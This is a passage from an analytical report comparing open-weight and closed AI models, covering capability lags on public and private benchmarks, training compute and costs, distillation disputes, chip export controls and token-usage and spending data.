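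The seven-month gap between Chinese and American models is twice the gap between open and closed models over nearly the same period. One cause is that Meta's American Llama models kept the best open models closer to the closed frontier in 2023 and 2024, while Chinese developers were further behind. Another is probably the rule for ties, because in the Chinese-American comparison Epoch treated two models as equal only if they were within one point of each other. By late 2025 the two comparisons were almost the same, since nearly all leading Chinese models were open and the American frontier was closed. In Raschka's figures for 3 December 2026, the best American open model, Ergo, was about three months behind the best Chinese one.

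Epoch AI has found longer lags on narrower skills. Its *Open-weight models* page puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. The lag is about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, which uses 60 photographs from three IKEA builds. The best score on that test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, so an open model seven months behind missed a large part of the improvement.

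The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI added 34 for its cyber version. *Domain-specific ECI* warns that domain-specific scores cannot show long-term trends, because Epoch scales them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The cyber scores can show how GLM-5.3 compares with closed models today, but comparing its lag with the cyber lag of 2024 requires other evidence.

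### Public and private tests

Developers can train, deliberately or by accident, on the questions in a public benchmark or on close copies of them. Open models do noticeably worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are hidden.

The clearest case is a test of DeepSeek V4 Pro by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), soon after the model's release in April. In DeepSeek's own results, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick those that made DeepSeek look weak. Some of CAISI's scores, in per cent of tasks solved, were as follows.

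| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Public | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Public | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | Public | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Public | 32 (estimated from a subset) | 46 | 71 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 46 | 63 | 79 |
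| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 44 | 60 | 78 |

On science, mathematics and software repairs, V4 Pro is ahead of Opus 4.6 or within five points of it. On the other three tests, it trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points and GPT-5.5 by at least 33. DeepSeek had not reported results for any of these three tests, which are also harder than the others. Easier tests leave little room for differences in score, as in mathematics, where every model scores above 90%. Test secrecy cannot fully explain the larger gaps, because the hacking challenges are public.

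On CAISI's overall scale, every additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times higher.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported a similar disagreement with a developer. Z.ai placed its model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, well below even Opus 4.6 and no better than V4 Pro. It matched GPT-5.2 overall, which had been released six months earlier, so its lag was about two months shorter than V4 Pro's.

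A wider comparison, covering 17 benchmarks, also found open models behind. It measured the time between a closed model first passing a threshold on a benchmark, usually a multiple of 5%, and an open model passing the same threshold. Based on about 110 such intervals, open models in the spring of 2026 were an estimated eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks and four to six months behind on public ones.

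Training towards the tests most likely explains the difference. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the closed American labs do, because they want to appear close behind. He adds that it would be "incredibly naive" to credit their standing to overfitting alone, and calls the models strong. Epoch explains the weaker private results the same way and takes them as a sign that its own estimate of the lag may be too short.

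Private tests also have faults, and several put open models at a disadvantage. Testers who want to protect secret questions often avoid the Chinese developers' own services and use other hosts, where software errors can lower a model's score. Some private questions have also reached closed labs. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, and testers have sent ARC-AGI puzzles to closed models through their APIs. If closed models scored higher as a result, they passed the thresholds too early and the lag looks longer than it is.

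Hosting errors cannot explain CAISI's eight-month estimate, however. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own rented servers and first checked the set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's published GPQA score. Eight months may still be too high for an average task, but DeepSeek's estimate of two months is almost certainly too low.

### Three eras of benchmarks

Cloutier and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, think it is a mistake to use one set of benchmarks for years, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. They divide the history into eras of early scaling, reasoning models, and agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools). They chose typical benchmarks for each era and ran most of the tests themselves. They set the best result on each benchmark to 100 and averaged the scores.

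In the first era, Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 in the summer of 2023, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. A year later, Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo with 86, and in December 2024 DeepSeek V3 came within two points of GPT-4o, the last closed model of that era. The second era had begun in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview. DeepSeek's R1 came within 12.1 points in January 2025, and an updated R1 closed the gap in May, 8.5 months after o1-preview.

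The third era begins with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Kimi K2.6 passed it 4.8 months later. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on these tests, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2.

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era. At that rate, the second era's 8.5 months would imply about 17 for the first. For the third era, 4.8 months is close to half of 8.5, but six months is a reduction of less than a third. How well the trend fits therefore depends partly on whether the third era's catch-up time is measured from Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, and three eras provide little data.

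Their catch-up time also differs slightly from the lag. An open model that passes the first closed model of an era may also have passed a stronger one released later, which would make its lag shorter than its catch-up time. The result for GLM-5.2 still looks solid, because CAISI also matched it with GPT-5.2, using mostly different tests.

Cloutier and colleagues doubt that their composite captures everything that matters in use. Kimi K3 scored higher on it than Claude Fable 5, but they preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because of the products Anthropic has built around it and partly because benchmarks don't fully reflect performance on real tasks.

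### One advance, several lags

The measured gap can depend more on the choice of benchmarks than on the date or the method. Raschka's 130-day lag on the Progress Index matches the time between OpenAI's release of o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 and the release of R1 on 20 January 2025. By that measure, open models took a little over four months to catch up. On the SemiAnalysis composite, they took 8.5 months. On WeirdML, whose tasks are private, they had still not caught up after 11 months, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025). None of R1, Qwen3, Kimi K2 or GLM-4.5 had matched the closed reasoning models on that benchmark.

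Kimi K3 produced an even sharper contrast in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. A week later, the British and American governments published a joint test of K3's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one benchmark, models try to turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running any code it chose on the target, while the strongest closed models reached it in 20 cases on average.

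Both results can be right. A headline about an erased lead was fair for web pages but badly wrong for exploits, and an average of the two results would have been little use to someone who needed only one of these skills.

Open models also seem to trail further on longer tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill. On simulated computer networks, where an attack can require 32 steps in the right order, it was almost seven months behind. AISI regards the second figure as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these networks. It also could not tell whether the model lacked hacking knowledge or the ability to keep a long plan going. Lambert similarly finds in his own use that open models cope less well with long inputs and need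 restarting more often.

All of these estimates rest on fewer independent observations than they appear to. Only a handful of models set a new record for open models in any year. R1 alone ended several of the intervals in the 17-benchmark comparison, so the 110 intervals are much less informative than 110 independent ones would be. That comparison also excludes intervals that have not ended, so it does not yet count any recent closed-model advance that open models will take a long time to match.

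### Closed models that are finished but unreleased

All these studies use release dates, although a developer may have a model working long before releasing it. Epoch notes that a closed lab may keep its strongest model to itself because of safety worries, business considerations or competition. Even a model that outsiders have tested can be missing from a comparison. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a score on Epoch's cyber index but not on its general one, because it has too few results.

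A lag between completion dates would be:

completion lag = release lag + closed model's wait − open model's wait

Cloutier and colleagues give the time between the end of training and release for two closed models. For GPT-4 it was 218 days. For Mythos it was 114 days, if training ended in mid-February 2026, as they assume, and the wait ended when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June. Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5 after another 175 days. Counted from the assumed end of Mythos's training, Ergo was therefore 289 days behind, minus any time Amazon held it back after finishing it. Accounting for these delays may change the measured gap substantially, but outsiders can seldom calculate the correction because developers rarely publish when training ended, and almost never for both models in a pair.

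Release dates are right for measuring access, because a hospital or software company cannot use an unreleased model. Completion dates would be better for judging which developer has the strongest technology.

The waits could also create a false trend if closed labs now spend longer on safety tests, because open models would seem to catch up faster even if they weren't improving any faster. Cloutier and colleagues reply that long waits are not new and that GPT-4's was longer than the one they assume for Mythos. Two cases are limited evidence, but they don't suggest that growing delays explain the shorter catch-up times.

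### Closing, steady or starting over

A chart circulating on Twitter in about June 2026 showed that open models' lag on another Artificial Analysis scale, the Intelligence Index, had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended the trend in a straight line, which reached zero on that date. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, did not take the forecast seriously. When he repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag was almost flat throughout, at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but it had risen moderately on most of the other benchmarks.

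On 3 December, the best open model was 93 days behind by Raschka's count. He used the Progress Index rather than the Intelligence Index, so this is not an exact test of the forecast, but it is close enough to count against the straight line, which was inconsistent with a three-month lag. An extrapolation made in January 2025 might have failed in the same way. On the 17-benchmark comparison, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 that month and has since grown on both public and private tests.

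The strongest evidence that the lag is shrinking comes from cybersecurity. AISI found that open models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind, and in July 2026 it put GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind. The same team made both measurements, so the change isn't due to a difference between evaluators. But AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, and Epoch's October estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 is at the upper end of AISI's July range. The trend is uncertain, but it matters because a shorter lag would give defenders less time to prepare.

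The estimates fit a cycle better than a steady decline in the closed labs' lead. The lead grows when a closed lab introduces a new kind of model, such as o1-preview, then shrinks as other developers work out how to build one (see the next section). A trend line fitted only to this second phase will always point towards zero, but over several years the average lead stays roughly flat. Dborin found this pattern, and Epoch's estimates of three and four months suggest it too.

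Within that cycle, open models are probably three to five months behind on broad collections of public tests and six to ten months behind on tests their developers could not prepare for. It is plausible that each cycle is shorter than the last, especially for coding, but much confidence in that trend would require data from at least one more cycle.

Lambert's account suggests where the next gap could open. He writes that the focus of benchmarking moves every 12 to 18 months, and that in April 2026 the closed labs were already pushing from coding into accounting, law and healthcare. He expects open models to struggle in those fields because the training data are more private than code, much of which is on GitHub. There was also very little evidence about how well any model did such work, so the closed labs could build a new lead for some time before it showed in the indexes.

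## Technical reports and compute estimates: how followers catch up

Open developers stay within months of the closed labs on much smaller budgets. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power ("compute") as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert calls it surprising that such differences have not widened the gap in capability. Followers compensate partly by getting more out of each chip and partly by reusing discoveries the leaders have already paid for.

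### DeepSeek's training bill

A common rule of thumb estimates the arithmetic that goes into a training run:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, but its mixture-of-experts design uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations under the rule of six operations per active parameter per token. A model of the same size that used every parameter for every token would have needed 18 times as many. Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10²⁴ operations for R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, and gives a speculative estimate of ten times that for OpenAI's o1.

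DeepSeek's technical report on V3 converts chip time into money by assuming a rental price for the Nvidia H800 chips it used:

2.788 million GPU hours × $2 per hour = $5.576 million

A GPU hour is one chip running for one hour. At $3 per hour, the 2.8 million GPU hours would have cost $8.4 million. That number of hours is plausible because it implies that each chip performed about 330 trillion operations per second, roughly a third of an H800's maximum in standard 16-bit arithmetic.

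The $5.6 million covers only the final training run. Taboga (2026) points out in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that it excludes earlier research and test runs. It also excludes salaries and the cost of serving customers. The excluded research probably accounts for most of the compute cost. Epoch AI finds that AI labs use most of their compute for experiments, and that MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

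A later peer-reviewed account put the compute for R1's reinforcement-learning stage at about $294,000. That stage started from the finished V3, so building R1 cost about 20 times as much in total, even before counting the research behind either model.

Stanford's AI Index, which Taboga cites for comparison, estimates compute costs of $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Outsiders made these estimates using their own assumptions about prices, and GPT-4 finished training in 2022, on older chips. DeepSeek's final run was cheap by comparison. But the investors who drove Nvidia's share price down 17% within days were reacting to a mostly self-reported figure that left out much of the cost of developing the ability to do such a run.

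### Two techniques and who adopted them

DeepSeek published its methods as well as its weights, so it is possible to follow individual techniques from one company to the next.

In May 2024 DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, a method for saving memory, with its V2 model. As a language model writes, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. This store grows with the length of the text and limits how many customers one chip can serve. The new method stores a compressed version of the results and expands it when needed. DeepSeek reported a store 93% smaller than that of its previous large model. Moonshot AI used the method in Kimi K2 in July 2025, Mistral AI in Mistral Large 3 that December, and Z.ai in GLM-5 in February 2026. These developers took 14 to 21 months to adopt it, perhaps because a developer must choose such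 a design before starting an expensive training run.

The other technique makes reinforcement learning cheaper. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The usual method needed a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how well an attempt should score. DeepSeek's group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), published in February 2024, dispenses with the second model. The model answers the same question several times, and the software compares each answer with the rest of the group:

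advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers are right and score 1, and the other six score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then reinforces the right answers and discourages the wrong ones. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, so developers need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

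DeepSeek's R1 made GRPO famous in January 2025. Alibaba used the method that spring for Qwen3, and Mistral AI used a modified version in June for its reasoning model Magistral. In July Alibaba's researchers published their own variant, designed to make training mixture-of-experts models more stable. DeepSeek's competitors had taken eighteen months or less to adopt the method and publish improvements to it.

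Epoch AI's main objection to the idea that clever methods will close the gap is that closed labs can read these papers too. If both sides become twice as efficient, a tenfold difference in compute is still tenfold. Some methods save more compute at larger scale, which favours the richer labs. OpenAI and Google also originated many of the biggest advances, including reasoning models.

### Reconstruction and staff

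Followers can often rebuild a method that its inventor keeps secret. Just knowing that something works tells other developers which line of research is worth funding. OpenAI published little about how it had trained o1, yet several labs had reasoning models within months, some of which used several times less training compute. Epoch AI cites an earlier case in which a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program, within seven months of its release.

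People also carry knowledge between companies. Some researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral AI, but others move the opposite way, and closed labs pay more. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Staff movement probably helps small companies get started more than it helps followers as a group.

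Even a developer that knew a rival's methods perfectly would need time to apply them. Epoch gives the example of a three-month training run, during which the leaders keep improving. Since open models lagged by an average of only about four months on Epoch's general index in early 2026, the leading open developers must have been preparing their own versions well before they could study the finished closed models.

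### What distillation transfers

Distillation lets a follower use a rival's model without knowing how the rival built it. The follower sends the stronger model many questions or tasks, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model on them. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this appeals to companies short of chips because they can reuse the result of one expensive query.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small project of this kind. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work.

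The method also has limits, which showed when DeepSeek used R1 to train smaller Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI compiled the percentage scores below.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen, large | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
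| Distilled Qwen, medium | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, small | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter model is within five points of R1 on MATH but 22 points behind on GPQA. A developer who reported only the MATH result would make it look as if distillation could nearly match R1 with very little compute. Epoch AI accordingly finds compute savings of several orders of magnitude on MATH and several-fold on GPQA. For broad capability, it weakly favours a several-fold saving, which would narrow but not close a tenfold compute gap. This is still the largest advantage it finds for followers on any route.

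### The dispute over distilling Claude

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying Claude's abilities. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and says the companies got around this through resellers, including one whose network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic.

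MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges with Claude, mostly about coding and using software tools. Moonshot AI had over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces training data for reasoning models. Others went beyond copying Claude's replies and used it to grade answers for reinforcement learning.

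Anthropic based its attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, other companies' observations. It said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and that MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic published no logs that outsiders could check. It also had an interest in the matter, as a competitor and as a supporter of export controls who cited the episode in arguing for them. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee that month, according to Just Security.

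None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. TechRadar reported that China's embassy in Washington has denied such claims and said that Beijing attaches great importance to intellectual property. Fortune (2026) discussed the complaint alongside Anthropic's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a company gained. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange, whereas roughly 4 billion are enough to distil R1. MiniMax could have learned a great deal. If its exchanges were the same length, DeepSeek would have collected about 1.2 billion tokens, so the February figures are much weaker evidence that DeepSeek's progress depended on Claude.

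Anthropic later reported far larger volumes. It told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. By September, it was attributing over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba from May through July, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Either the traffic rose sharply in July or Anthropic had found more of it. Anthropic also attributed 23 million exchanges to Moonshot AI over those three months, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

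In a joint advisory on 8 September, three US security agencies claimed that distillation campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported. China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims "groundless and legally unsound". At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

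Distillation is not illegal in itself, and American labs routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones. Much of the disagreement is about false accounts and breaches of contract, since the terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using outputs to train competing models. As of mid-October, Washington had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist for distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

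If distillation were the core of the Chinese strategy, blocking it should slow Chinese developers down. In October Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. The following month, one person familiar with Z.ai said that increasingly effective safeguards had helped delay its next flagship, GLM-5.5, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which was built on an existing model. The delay supports the view that distillation matters, but it is far from proving that distillation is the main cause of the catch-up. Lambert had predicted in the mid-2026 Interconnects post that changes in distillation would not decide the balance of capability.

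The safeguards also cause problems for other customers. Some developers had to update their software, and Anthropic acknowledged that its filters could block harmless requests, though in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

### Imitation on long tasks

A mathematical argument suggests that a model trained only by imitation will struggle with long tasks. Suppose it makes a mistake at each step with probability e, the mistakes are independent, and a single one ruins the task. The probability of failing somewhere in T steps is then:

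P(failure) = 1 − (1 − e)^T

With a 1% error rate per step, a 10-step task fails 9.6% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and a 100-step task fails 63.4% of the time. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this reasoning in 2023 against language models in general, including closed ones.

This applies especially to distillation because the follower's model is trained mostly on the stronger model's successful attempts and gets little practice in the situations its own mistakes create. Small differences in reliability also matter more on longer tasks. Over 100 steps, a model with a 1% error rate per step succeeds 37% of the time, and one with a 2% rate succeeds only 13% of the time. This would fit AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 trailed further on long simulated attacks than on short tasks.

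The weakest assumption is that one mistake makes the whole task fail. A coding agent that breaks a program usually gets an error message and can try again. If it repairs nine out of ten mistakes, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the failure rate over 100 steps falls from 63.4% to 9.5%. Mistakes are also not independent, since a hard task has a few difficult steps and many easy ones.

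Reinforcement learning is the more important answer because it trains a model on its own attempts, including the bad ones, which imitation does not do. Epoch AI and Lambert both expect followers to need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own, and GRPO's spread shows that they are doing it. The formula is a good argument against relying on copying alone, but no leading open developer does that.

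Closed labs may still have an advantage in training on user feedback. Lambert points to tools such as Claude Code, where people use agents for real work and their reactions could feed directly into training. In the Interconnects post, he calls this the first clear technical area in which closed labs could dominate. An open developer sees much less of that feedback when its models run on other companies' computers.

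### Chips, export controls and who owns the compute

Reinforcement learning and experiments require chips, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the best ones. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with an earlier version of the rules. The restrictions may also have encouraged Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that after the 2022 controls Chinese research shifted towards subjects such as model compression and cheaper inference.

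They also counted forks, which are copies of a software project that programmers make to work on it. Around major US policy events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per language-model project associated with China, compared with 0.012 for American ones. The comparison with American projects helps rule out a worldwide surge of interest, but Chinese developers may have had other reasons to turn to open software in the same weeks, so this evidence is not enough to conclude that export controls created China's open models.

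China's own chips are a long way from replacing Nvidia's. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined one of the country's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated its power capacity from satellite images of the cooling equipment, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that it held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older Huawei chips. A 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an Nvidia H100, so the site's computing capacity equals about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

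That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The gap across the industry is also large. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expected Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. Memory chips are one bottleneck, and Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented.

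Horinger's capacity understates what Chinese developers can use, however, because they also rent Nvidia chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put this remote capacity at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026. That is twelve times Horinger's capacity and a little less than Colossus 2's, although many Chinese companies share it.

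A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires licences for much of this overseas capacity. People who spoke to The Business Times said Moonshot AI expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access entirely. In October, before the rule, researchers at DeepSeek estimated that the American lead could grow to nine months, from between three and six, if distillation became impossible. This estimate deserves less weight because its source, Parekh (2026) in *AI*, is a newsletter post retelling a news report. Because the chip rule and the distillation safeguards arrived within months of each other, it will be hard to tell which caused any slowdown in 2027.

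Supporters of export controls argue that compute is the one advantage China cannot quickly copy. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. If the estimate is right, a change in American export policy could affect the lag more than any technique in DeepSeek's papers.

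Compute is concentrated within the West as well. Nvidia's four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI, which names Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle as the largest owners of its chips. If five buyers had 10% each, they would add only 0.05 to an HHI of Nvidia's sales. This understates their position because it leaves out the chips Google designs for itself and several of these companies' stakes in OpenAI or Anthropic. Open weights do not reduce this concentration, because downloading a model does not provide the chips needed to train its successor.

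### Release intervals and the pace of innovation

Frontier models now appear much more often than they did in 2023. Cloutier and colleagues calculated that the average interval between frontier releases fell from 213 days in the early scaling era to 120 days in the reasoning era and 51 days in the agent era. Rivalry is an obvious explanation, since a lab that waits half a year now risks being overtaken by a model that anyone can download.

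But the intervals measure how often companies release models, and a release can be a small improvement. OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mainly to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster. Moving from Claude Fable 5 to 5.1 may likewise take only further training of an existing model, which is much quicker than training a new one from scratch. The interval also depends on how many companies are counted. The 51-day average is for OpenAI and Anthropic, and if it combines their releases, each company takes about 102 days between its own.

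Larger budgets, more chips, AI coding tools and competition among the closed labs could also have shortened the intervals without any pressure from open models. OpenAI introduced reasoning models before R1 gave it an open rival, and Anthropic's lead in coding agents gave OpenAI a strong reason to hurry in 2026 regardless of what Moonshot AI did.

The evidence that open rivals have sped up innovation is stronger for methods than for the frontier. GRPO and DeepSeek's memory-saving design spread between companies, and other developers could build on them more directly than if the methods had been secret. The most direct evidence for the frontier is Taboga's observation that American companies responded to Kimi K3 with rapid product releases. Those companies must have finished most of the work by then, so K3 probably affected the release dates more than the models.

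## Usage and spending records: who buys which models

Traffic and billing records show which models people use and pay for, at least on the services that publish them. In 2025, closed models led in both tokens and spending. By August 2026, open-weight models processed more than half of the tokens on two large routing services, but closed models still accounted for 86% of spending on one of them.

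### 2025: cheap open models, mostly closed purchases

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues studied customers who buy tokens through an API. They collected prices and token counts from OpenRouter's website, partly from archived copies, and took capability scores from Artificial Analysis. They checked many of their findings against usage data from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Two of the four researchers worked for Microsoft and a third had a post at Amazon, and both companies sell access to models.

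At equal benchmark scores, open models cost about 90% less than closed ones, yet their share of tokens stayed below 30%. They gained share until August 2025 and then lost some of it. There was no shortage of supply, since the number of inference providers rose from 27 to 90 during the year and more than 20 of them offered some of the open models.

Price and benchmark scores explain only part of what customers bought. Their choices also depended on the type of work: they used models close to the frontier for programming, but much weaker ones for role-play and translation. Some customers were also loyal to one family of models. When Anthropic released a new Sonnet model, most of its traffic came from older Sonnets and little from other companies' models. The share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of these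 firms still sent over 90% of their traffic to a single model.

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found an even larger closed lead in OpenRouter data from May to September 2025. Closed models had 80% of tokens and over 95% of revenue, and cost about six times as much per token on average. These figures are consistent with each other. If an average open token costs 1 and an average closed token costs 6, the closed share of revenue is:

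(0.80 × 6) / (0.80 × 6 + 0.20 × 1) = 96%

Taboga, citing the same study, gives average prices of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, which would make the ratio about eight instead of six. That would raise the closed share of revenue only to 97%.

### The estimate of $24.8 billion in unused savings

Nagle and Yue also estimated how much customers could have saved by switching from closed models to open ones that were both cheaper and better on benchmarks. For OpenRouter, they put the saving at $104 million to $146 million in 2025, or 57% to 80% of all spending there, depending on how they matched the models.

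To extend this to the whole market, they needed an estimate of its size. Their preferred estimate, $35.1 billion for 2025, comes from survey data by the investment firm Menlo Ventures and implies savings of $24.8 billion a year. They also tried $42.7 billion, based on Google's published token volumes, and $60.4 billion, based on OpenAI's estimated API revenue. Across all three, savings range from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

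The extrapolation is the weakest part of the estimate. The OpenRouter figures imply that customers spent about $180 million there in 2025, so the preferred estimate scales up one platform's results by a factor of almost 200. The size of the market is also uncertain. Demirer and colleagues cite a Menlo Ventures estimate that companies' spending on API access had reached $8.4 billion by mid-2025. That figure probably covers fewer kinds of spending than the $35.1 billion, but applying the same savings rate of about 70% to it would give savings of only about $6 billion.

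The estimate also assumes that buyers care only about benchmark scores and price. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that switching costs, trust in a brand and reluctance to use foreign models also matter, but say they cannot measure these separately. Open models also do worse on private tests than on public ones, so some closed models that looked inferior on public benchmarks were probably better at the customer's actual task.

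The $24.8 billion estimate of unused savings leaves out some of the value of open models, such as what people learn from them or build by fine-tuning them. Nagle and Yue put the direct savings that customers were already getting at $350 million to $1.23 billion, at most a twentieth of the unused savings. The large total is good evidence that something besides price and public scores guided purchases in 2025, but much weaker evidence that customers were wasting that much money.

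### Open models overtake closed ones on OpenRouter

OpenRouter's customers moved most of their traffic away from the leading American labs within months. Taboga estimated weekly use of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI at three dates.

| Week beginning | All tokens (trillions) | Closed models of the four labs (trillions) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
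| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

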